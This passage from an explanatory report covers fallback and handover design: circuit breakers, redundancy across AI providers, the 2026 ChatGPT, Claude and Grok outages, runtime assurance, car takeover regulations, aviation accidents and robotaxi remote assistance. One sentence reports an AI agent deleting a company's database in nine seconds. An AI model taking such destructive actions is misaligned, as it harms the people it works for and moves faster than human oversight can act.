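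Retries can also overload a service that is already under strain. If three programs call one another in a chain and each makes up to four attempts, one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the service at the end. Programs can wait longer after each attempt and add a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. This spreads the load but still sends requests to a service that cannot answer them.

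On 2 June 2026, a configuration change caused an outage at OpenAI by making one internal service connect repeatedly to another, which used up capacity that several products shared (OpenAI, 2026). Some ChatGPT users could not log in, and developers' programs waited longer for responses. Codex, the company's coding tool, rejected valid requests with the error code for "too many requests" because the component that limits how often users can send requests depended on something that had failed. A program that receives this code normally waits and tries again, but in this case it would have done better to switch to another model.

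A circuit breaker is a piece of software that stops pointless retries. It sits between a program and a service the program calls, and works like the electrical switch it is named after:

1. **Closed.** Requests pass through, as current flows through a closed circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open.** When failures reach a threshold, the breaker stops sending requests. The program gets an error immediately and can start its next fallback, while the failing service has a chance to recover.
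3. **Half-open.** After a set time, the breaker lets through one or a few test requests. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again and restarts the timer.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a page of advice for companies that build AI agents, gives example settings for a circuit breaker. The breaker might open when half the requests in a 60-second window fail or after five timeouts in a row, and then test the service every 30 seconds. AWS offers no measurements to support these numbers.

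Suppose an assistant sends a request to a model every three seconds, each request times out after 30 seconds, and the model is down for ten minutes. Without a breaker, all 200 requests wait 30 seconds before the assistant tries anything else. If a breaker opens after five timeouts and waits 30 seconds before each test, it opens 42 seconds into the outage, after 14 requests have gone out. Nine test requests then fail, and the other 177 requests go straight to the fallback. However, the breaker may stay open for up to a minute after the model recovers.

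A circuit breaker counts only what its designers have defined as a failure. Like a health check, it misses nonsensical answers that arrive on time unless it also counts answers that fail a content check.

### Two providers and a shared cause

Once the breaker has opened, the assistant might switch to a model from another company. How much this helps depends on how often both companies' models fail at the same time.

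Suppose each of two providers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), so a customer who can switch between them has no service for about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that 10% of each provider's downtime comes from causes that disable both providers at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems. The shared outages take up 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, or 8.76 hours a year. Each provider is also down separately for 0.9% of the time, and those outages overlap by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time, or about 43 minutes a year. In total, the customer has no service for about 9.5 hours a year, almost eleven times as long as before.

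A third provider with the same weakness would remove nearly all of the 43 minutes but none of the 8.76 hours. Halving the shared portion to 5% would cut the total to about 5.2 hours. A backup that has less in common with the main provider therefore helps the customer more than an additional backup would.

The calculation assumes that switching is instant and always works. On 23 July 2026, a supplier's maintenance system removed network routes that carried OpenAI's traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that errors began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time and that engineers started moving traffic away from the region more than an hour later, at about 8:49. The supplier had restored the region's connections by about 11:26, but its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a network with traffic, then came on in other regions and dropped traffic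 there. Services did not fully recover until about 2:26 p.m., so the protection prolonged the outage by up to three hours. This looks like an example of a problem AWS warns about, in which recovery mechanisms work separately but fail in combination.

A backup also needs enough capacity for everyone who will use it. On 14 July, a configuration change accidentally sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a smaller part of the available capacity. According to OpenAI (2026), the overload made requests fail for about 40 minutes. A backup sized for occasional use could fail in the same way when all the main system's users switch to it.

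Redundancy helps even less with silent failures. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistakes, so a second model may confirm the first one's error.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that day. The companies' status updates and statements give the following times, in Pacific time:

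| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17 a.m. |

The Claude times come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, recorded an outage of 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The times of the routing error come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors. OpenAI marked its incident as resolved at 9:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors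 across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Even after that, OpenAI warned, people who controlled Codex remotely might need to pair their phones with it again.

The Claude and Grok outages may have had the same cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed companies that rent its computing capacity. Earlier that year, Anthropic had announced an agreement to use all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Claude's errors also began within minutes of Grok's. But Anthropic did not name the infrastructure that had failed, and it also rents capacity from other companies.

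ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, the users' fallback would have spread the failure. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention such a surge, but its explanation does not rule one out.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared failure further up the supply chain, and the large cloud companies reported no major outage. Chance alone would rarely produce such an overlap. If three independent services were each down 1% of the time, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. These three overlapped for at least 34 minutes. But that calculation is based on outages being spread evenly over the year, and real ones tend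 to cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, so overlaps are more likely than it suggests.

Whatever the cause, a customer who used Claude with Grok as a backup lost both. Switching to an older Claude model might not have helped either. At 6:50 a.m., Anthropic listed Mythos 5 and 5.1, Fable 5 and 5.1, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6 as affected. By 8:25, only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were still affected, so a customer who had switched from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 would still have been waiting for the backup after the main model had recovered. AWS's example fallback chain goes from one Claude model to another, which helps when a single model fails but may not help when Anthropic's infrastructure fails.

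Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in the service history of Google's cloud. A small model running on the customer's own computer would not have depended on shared data centres, though its output would have been of somewhat lower quality.

### Telling the user

Switching to a weaker model keeps the service running, and the user may not know it has happened. Microsoft accepts this in some cases, noting that users may not notice an automatic fallback that differs little from normal operation. When the difference is noticeable, Microsoft asks designers to consider telling users or letting them choose, particularly in early versions, when the stakes are high, or when the users are experts. Some people might prefer a familiar older method to a more accurate new one.

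*Errors + Graceful Failure*, from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, focuses more on what the user can do next. For example, a system that cannot predict next year's flight prices should explain that it lacks the data and suggest trying again in a month. PAIR compares a fallback to a waiter who offers Pepsi when the kitchen has run out of Coke. But the waiter should think twice before recommending the closest substitute for a dish if it contains a common allergen. When the stakes are high, Microsoft advises designers to tell the user about the substitute, and Google advises them to check first that it is safe. Medical and financial products need to do both. AWS is stricter about disclosure than either company and recommends notifying the user whenever a fallback lowers quality.

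None of the three companies reports having tested this advice, but the slow detection that Tan and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt Microsoft's criterion of whether users would notice. A fallback model that is right 85% of the time instead of 90% makes 50% more errors, yet most people would finish a session without noticing the change. These users most need to be told, because they will keep trusting the answers as much as before. A small average difference can also hide a large one on a particular task, such as reading tables or writing in Welsh.

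The argument against announcing every switch between models is that people learn to ignore frequent notices, as they do false alarms. Microsoft lists repeated disruption among the pitfalls of fallback. A permanent label on each answer showing which model produced it avoids interrupting users and lets them recheck the weaker model's work later. An interruption is justified when the backup model lacks an ability the task needs. The message should name that ability, as in "cannot open attachments", so that users know what to do differently. Most people would not learn this from "Backup model in use".

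### Runtime assurance

A circuit breaker reacts to failures that have already happened. That is acceptable for a chatbot, but an aircraft may not survive the first one. Runtime assurance is meant to act before the harm occurs. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the work, and a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when the system gets close to a safety boundary. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

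1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would leave the system at the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that point, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over immediately and, for example, brakes.
5. Once the system is well inside the boundary again, the complex controller may resume. Designers make this margin wider than the one for taking over, so that control does not flicker between the two.

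The simple controller has to take over well before the robot reaches danger. A hypothetical delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the brakes take another tenth to respond, the robot travels a further 0.4 metres before it starts to slow, so the controller must take over at least 1.4 metres from an obstacle. At twice the speed, that distance rises to 4.8 metres. Adding several more metres for caution would make the robot stop for everyone who walked past.

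The F-16 fighter has a safety system of this kind, with the human pilot as the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Because it takes over so late, it does not interfere with deliberate low flying. It has saved pilots who lost consciousness during hard turns.

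Engineers can prove that a simple braking controller will stop the robot in time, but only if the proof's assumptions hold. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop, so a takeover at 1.4 metres comes too late. The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If both controllers rely on the same faulty sensor, they can fail together, which is another common-cause failure. A false reading can cause even a simple controller to act wrongly, as happened with MCAS.

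Runtime assurance also needs a measurable boundary, such as a limit on distance, speed or temperature. Nobody has an equation for when medical advice becomes misleading, so a chatbot cannot have the same kind of guarantee.

### When stopping is dangerous, and what robots add

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. In other cases, stopping takes away something the user depends on. PAIR gives the example of a navigation system that stops giving directions in rush-hour traffic in an unfamiliar place. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can become a hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

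People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours if their insulin pump stops. When an automated system loses its glucose sensor, it therefore commonly returns to a preset background dose, which needs no sensor. The system still delivers insulin but no longer adjusts the dose automatically, and the user has to check their glucose another way.

A safe state may also last only a limited time. Many drones that lose contact with their remote control first hover, in case the signal returns. Hovering uses up the battery, so the drone then flies back to where it took off, or lands where it is if the battery is too low. Flying back requires satellite positioning and enough charge for the trip. Landing in place requires much less, but the drone may come down in water.

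Robots that handle objects need further steps. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that a software request can usually start again from the same point, but a robot's failure may damage an object or leave it where the original plan cannot continue. The survey gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Repeating the movement might work in the last case but would probably fail in the other two, and it could knock the cup over in any of them.

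A robot's fallback plan must have it look again before it retries. Gao and colleagues note that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp, so the robot also needs other evidence that the second attempt worked. If the first attempt failed because the grip was unsuitable, the robot should try a different one. A small push can sometimes show how an object responds to force, but pushing a full cup could spill it.

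If further attempts are too risky, the robot has to stop, but cutting its power is not always safe. A wheeled robot without power usually stays where it is, but a two-legged one can fall on somebody. An arm holding a pan of hot oil should put the pan down and move clear before shutting down. An arm supporting a person must keep its grip until help arrives. A robot that has to act to reach or maintain a safe state needs power and working motors and sensors to do so.

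Gao and colleagues list recovery, safe termination and assistance as the possible responses when a robot fails. They warn that although reducing human interventions may save money, withholding necessary help can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished. A developer who judges robots by how rarely they call for help may end up with robots that retry for too long.

A call for help is useful only if the person who answers it can act. According to PAIR, that person needs to be aware of the situation and know what to do next and how to do it. Microsoft's list of pitfalls includes unclear or late signals to take over, and people not knowing how to take control or what to do once they have it.

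## Handing control to a driver or a remote helper

A handover is the transfer of control of a moving machine from its automation to a person. It works only if the person can notice the request, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it before the hazard arrives. The time available for these four steps is called the time budget. Cars are the best-studied case, because regulators have written time limits into their rules and researchers have timed thousands of people taking over.

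### The time budget

A car at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres a second, so ten seconds is 333 metres of road. In an invented example, an automated car at that speed detects a stationary lorry 333 metres ahead and sounds an alarm. The driver needs:

1. 1.5 seconds to notice the alarm and look up (50 metres)
2. 3 seconds to understand that the lorry is not moving and that there is traffic in the next lane (100 metres)
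3. 1 second to decide to brake (33 metres)
4. 0.5 seconds to reach the pedal (17 metres)

That uses 200 metres and leaves 133. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the car in 93 metres (v²/2a), about 41 metres short of the lorry.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that using a handheld device delayed drivers by an average of 1.33 seconds. If the driver in this example is using a phone, the car travels another 44 metres during that delay and hits the lorry at about 24 km/h.

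Some failures happen too fast for a person to step in. An AI agent once deleted a company's database in nine seconds, less time than most people would need to work out what it was doing. As Bainbridge argued, the response to failures this fast has to be automatic.

### Which driving levels count on a person

The engineering society SAE International divides driving automation into levels from 0, with none, to 5, with full automation everywhere. The main practical difference between the upper levels is who has to act when the automation cannot:

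| Level | What the driver may do while it is on | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing but supervise | The driver, at any moment and perhaps without a warning |
| 3 | Other things, while staying ready | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Anything, within the areas or conditions the system covers | The system |
| 5 | Anything, anywhere | The system |

Level 2 automation is already common. An official quoted in The Star's *UN* (2024) says the rules expect its drivers to keep their attention on traffic, but the automation reduces that attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It found that people using Level 2 automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, although their mental workload was no different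 from that of manual driving.

Trust in the automation adds to the problem. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people supervised a highly but not perfectly reliable test car as it followed another vehicle. When the researchers staged a conflict, 28% of the participants crashed, mainly because they trusted the car to handle it.

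Level 3 lets the driver look away, so the car has to give a warning and enough time to respond. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the driver's seat, so the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, usually a stop, for when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. Which state carries the least risk depends on the circumstances. Stopping on a hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but stopping in the lane may still be safer than driving on with a failed sensor.

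Moving to a safer place can itself do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been a sensible response. The car therefore tried to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres.

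### What UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand, and it works as follows:

1. The car issues the demand as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. If it knows about the event beforehand, as with a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there.
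2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. Anything unrelated to driving disappears from the built-in screens.
3. The warning becomes stronger within four seconds.
4. The driver takes over by switching the system off, by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Merely taking hold of the wheel also counts, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking.
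5. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane, or somewhere safer if it is able to change lanes.

A car that stayed at 120 km/h for the full ten seconds and then braked at that rate would travel 333 + 139 = 472 metres and take about 18 seconds to stop. If a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, there is no time for this. The driver can therefore be the fallback only for problems that allow ten seconds. The regulation makes the car responsible for emergency braking, even during a transition demand. After a severe failure, the car may also start its minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

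The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds without a response it issues a transition demand. Under these limits, a car whose driver fell asleep could take 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds to start its manoeuvre, during which it would cover 1.8 kilometres at 120 km/h. The car can still drive itself during that time, so the delay is dangerous only if something else goes wrong.

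The UN adopted a broader set of rules, for cars that need no driver, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules, which do not cover systems that only assist a driver, to take effect in January 2027. The rules have two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation, because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements.

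Both rely more on the manufacturer's own safety work than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. It also has to write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This approach suits driverless cars because nobody can list every situation they will meet, but it gives outsiders fewer numbers to check than Regulation 157 does with its four and ten seconds.

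Under the new texts, a failing car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", and manufacturers must report cases in which a car needed to reach one and failed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026, SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, because the draft did not define an unsafe place. If the final text keeps that wording, regulators could miss the kind of stop that has caused robotaxis the most trouble.

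### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time began at the request, or at the event that made a takeover necessary, and ended when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range reflects how much time people had. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and saw no reason to hurry. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that takeover time measures motivation as well as ability. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel.

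Comparisons within the same study show what makes a difference when other conditions stay equal:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Handheld device in use | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
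| Sound instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious and begin sooner. The practice effect matters most for judging the rest of the evidence, because in 92 of the 129 studies each person went through several conditions. Many of the measured takeovers were therefore not the driver's first, whereas a real one may well be.

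The most recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), examined 100 articles and looked at how much time a car should give a driver to take over. It split this time budget into the takeover time and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. Experiments have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and seven is a common choice. In one experiment, drivers at 120 km/h started to act after an average of 2.10 seconds when given five seconds and 2.89 when given seven. The experimenters still concluded that drivers needed at least seven seconds. Across the studies with suitable data, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00, so drivers needed most of the budget after they first touched the controls.

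A longer time budget helps only up to a point. Drivers may look up after a very early request, see nothing wrong, and take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve and then slowly worsen as the budget grows, though they present this as a hypothesis to test. They propose that cars predict how long each driver will need, partly from cameras in the cabin, and adjust the budget accordingly. Such a car could warn a distracted driver earlier about a motorway exit, but not about an obstacle that its sensors had only just detected.

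### What the stopwatch leaves out

An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the ones likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed the usual log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% would need more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers would have responded faster under pressure. But most of the averages leave out drivers who never responded.

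A driver can take over quickly but badly. Researchers commonly measure takeover time up to the moment the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%, and a driver can do either without knowing what is ahead. The time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, so the differences in takeover time come from how long they spend thinking. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies recorded fast but hazardous responses, with violent braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload.

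Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators. One is the shortest time to collision during the takeover. A higher value seems safer, but a driver can achieve it by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the others used simulators. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to react. They also know they are being studied, so they probably expect something to happen, which may make them faster. Simulators are better for finding which of two designs lets drivers take over faster than for predicting how many seconds a driver will need on the road. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with an average of 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were testing the cars and it was their job to watch for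 trouble. Neither kind of study has covered the case that matters most for safety, a tired owner who has not had to take over for months.

### Air France 447: a fast takeover that failed

Aviation has decades more experience with handovers. Papadimitriou and colleagues list Air France flight 447 among the accidents linked to a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the crash in 2012.

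On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, while the captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots took the controls almost at once, which would count as an excellent takeover in driving studies that measure how quickly a person takes control.

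That co-pilot then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that air met the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up. It had left its normal range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

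The co-pilots had a simple fallback. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a known nose angle and engine power, which keep an aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure. The BEA found that startle played a major role, and that neither had been trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in using the procedure there. They had never practised the task, which is a separate problem from skill fading through lack of use.

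The aircraft's design added to the confusion. The fault that disconnected the autopilot also removed the automatic protection against stalling. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the airflow readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, so someone judging each action by its result would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

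Regulation 157 requires a car to keep driving during a transition demand, whereas this autopilot stopped the moment it alerted the crew. It could not work normally without airspeed readings. But if it had held the existing nose angle and power for a minute, the aircraft would probably have kept flying safely while the crew worked out what had happened.

### The 737 MAX: seconds on paper

The designers of the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilot reaction time that they had not tested under realistic conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Following US guidance, the designers assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

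In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control, activated wrongly. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS. Its test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom, which was an easier problem than the one facing the crews that crashed, who also had to deal with other alarms, including a shaking control column. The Board recommended that manufacturers account for every alarm a fault would set off when they estimate how pilots will respond.

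Pilots also had to correct MCAS repeatedly. They could raise the nose with a switch on the control column, but MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the captain of Lion Air flight 610 countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, in the same cockpit, without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. Without that knowledge, the first officer applied less, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

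The previous day, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. After several activations, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. So the planned fallback could work, but there was no justification for assuming that a crew would find it in seconds.

### How a robotaxi gets help

A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, and its passengers may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive. When its software meets something it can't resolve, it can contact a person in an operations centre. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, described its version in 2024:

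1. The car sends a request with live views from its cameras. It may already have stopped.
2. A remote assistant answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
3. The car's software weighs the answer against what its own sensors show, and does the driving itself.

Step 3 makes this different from remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres during a quarter-second connection delay, which is a serious problem for someone steering but trivial for someone answering a question. The assistant does not have to react to a hazard in time, because the car can wait for an answer. But a slow answer can leave the car blocking a traffic lane and holding up everyone behind it, including ambulances.

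Much like Bainbridge's operator called in by an alarm, the remote assistant has to judge a situation they have just joined, in this case an unfamiliar street seen through a few camera views. They don't have to grab a wheel in two seconds, as a driver might, but a wrong answer can still send the car the wrong way.

### When every car asks at once

How many assistants a company needs depends on how often its cars ask. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars in which every request needs one minute of an assistant's time. The average number of assistants at work is the number of requests an hour divided by 60:

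| Requests an hour | How often each car asks | Assistants occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every 10 hours | About 2 |
| 1,000 | Every hour | 17 |
| 6,000 | Every 10 minutes | 100 |

A company needs more remote assistants than the average workload requires, because requests arrive at random and sometimes coincide. With 100 requests an hour and two assistants, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of more than two minutes. Four assistants cut it to about three seconds, and ten would seem more than enough on an ordinary day.

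Then suppose something changes across the whole city, and every car needs help again ten minutes after each answer. Ten assistants can help only ten cars a minute. The queue grows until about 100 cars are driving, 10 are getting help and 890 are standing still, each waiting about 89 minutes for a one-minute answer. The staffing calculation did not cover this kind of common-cause failure because it treated the cars' requests as independent.

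On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. A spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

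The problem was probably the number of requests arriving in the same few minutes, not the total amount of work. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a full minute of help, 20 assistants could have finished the 117 hours of work in about six hours. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. At a minute per request, they could answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each car. That is plenty for ordinary traffic, but if every car needed help every ten minutes, there would be 18,000 requests an hour.

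Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they would hesitate less before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. Reducing requests for remote help is cheaper than employing enough assistants for the busiest hour of the year. But it also removes some human checks when the streets are more confusing than usual, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle those junctions well on their own.

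Remote help also depends on a working network connection. In August 2023 up to ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked the streets. Cruise said that phones at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network linking the cars to its staff, a problem that more assistants would not have solved. In June 2022 a group of Cruise cars had blocked a junction elsewhere in the city until employees arrived and moved them by hand. Sending employees is a slow last resort, and in a blackout they would be stuck in the same traffic.

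### California's freeway ban

Remote help is of no use if the car does not detect the problem. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. If the cars did not register either situation as one they could not handle, nothing would have triggered a stop or a request for help.

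California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department had already required corrective action, but the cars kept entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that there had been no collision. It then stopped driving on freeways everywhere else. It had been using them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars still carried passengers on city streets, so the ban worked as a fallback mode that limited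 the cars to roads where the regulator still accepted them.

The company's overall safety record is strong. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The difference is large, even allowing for the company having done the analysis itself.

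The figure does not resolve the regulator's objection, however. Waymo opened freeways to the public only in late 2025, so most of those miles were probably on slower streets. The figure also counts only injuries, so it leaves out a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone or blocks a junction for an hour during a power cut. The department did not have to wait for a collision to conclude that road workers on foot behind the cones were at risk.

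## Whether people can still take over: awareness, skill and the amount of automation

Extra time to take over helps only if the person understands the situation and can still do the task. Automation can weaken both awareness and skill. People pay less attention to a task they aren't doing, so their situation awareness can fall within a single session. Their skill can also fade over months or years without practice, as Bainbridge argued. Most of the evidence on awareness comes from simulations lasting a few hours, while much of the evidence on fading skill comes from professionals at work.

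### The lumberjack hypothesis

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare automation to trees: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Under this lumberjack hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves routine work and gives people less to do, but when the automation fails, people who had more of it perform worse than people who had less, because they have lost track of the situation. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid, but should perform worse when the aid makes an error.

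Three of these researchers had tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings:

1. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero.
2. They ranked the same conditions by result, such as speed or accuracy. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they tied.
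3. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau.
4. They averaged the taus across the experiments.

Kendall's tau compares conditions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the condition with more automation has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a higher score, to −1, when it always goes with a lower one.

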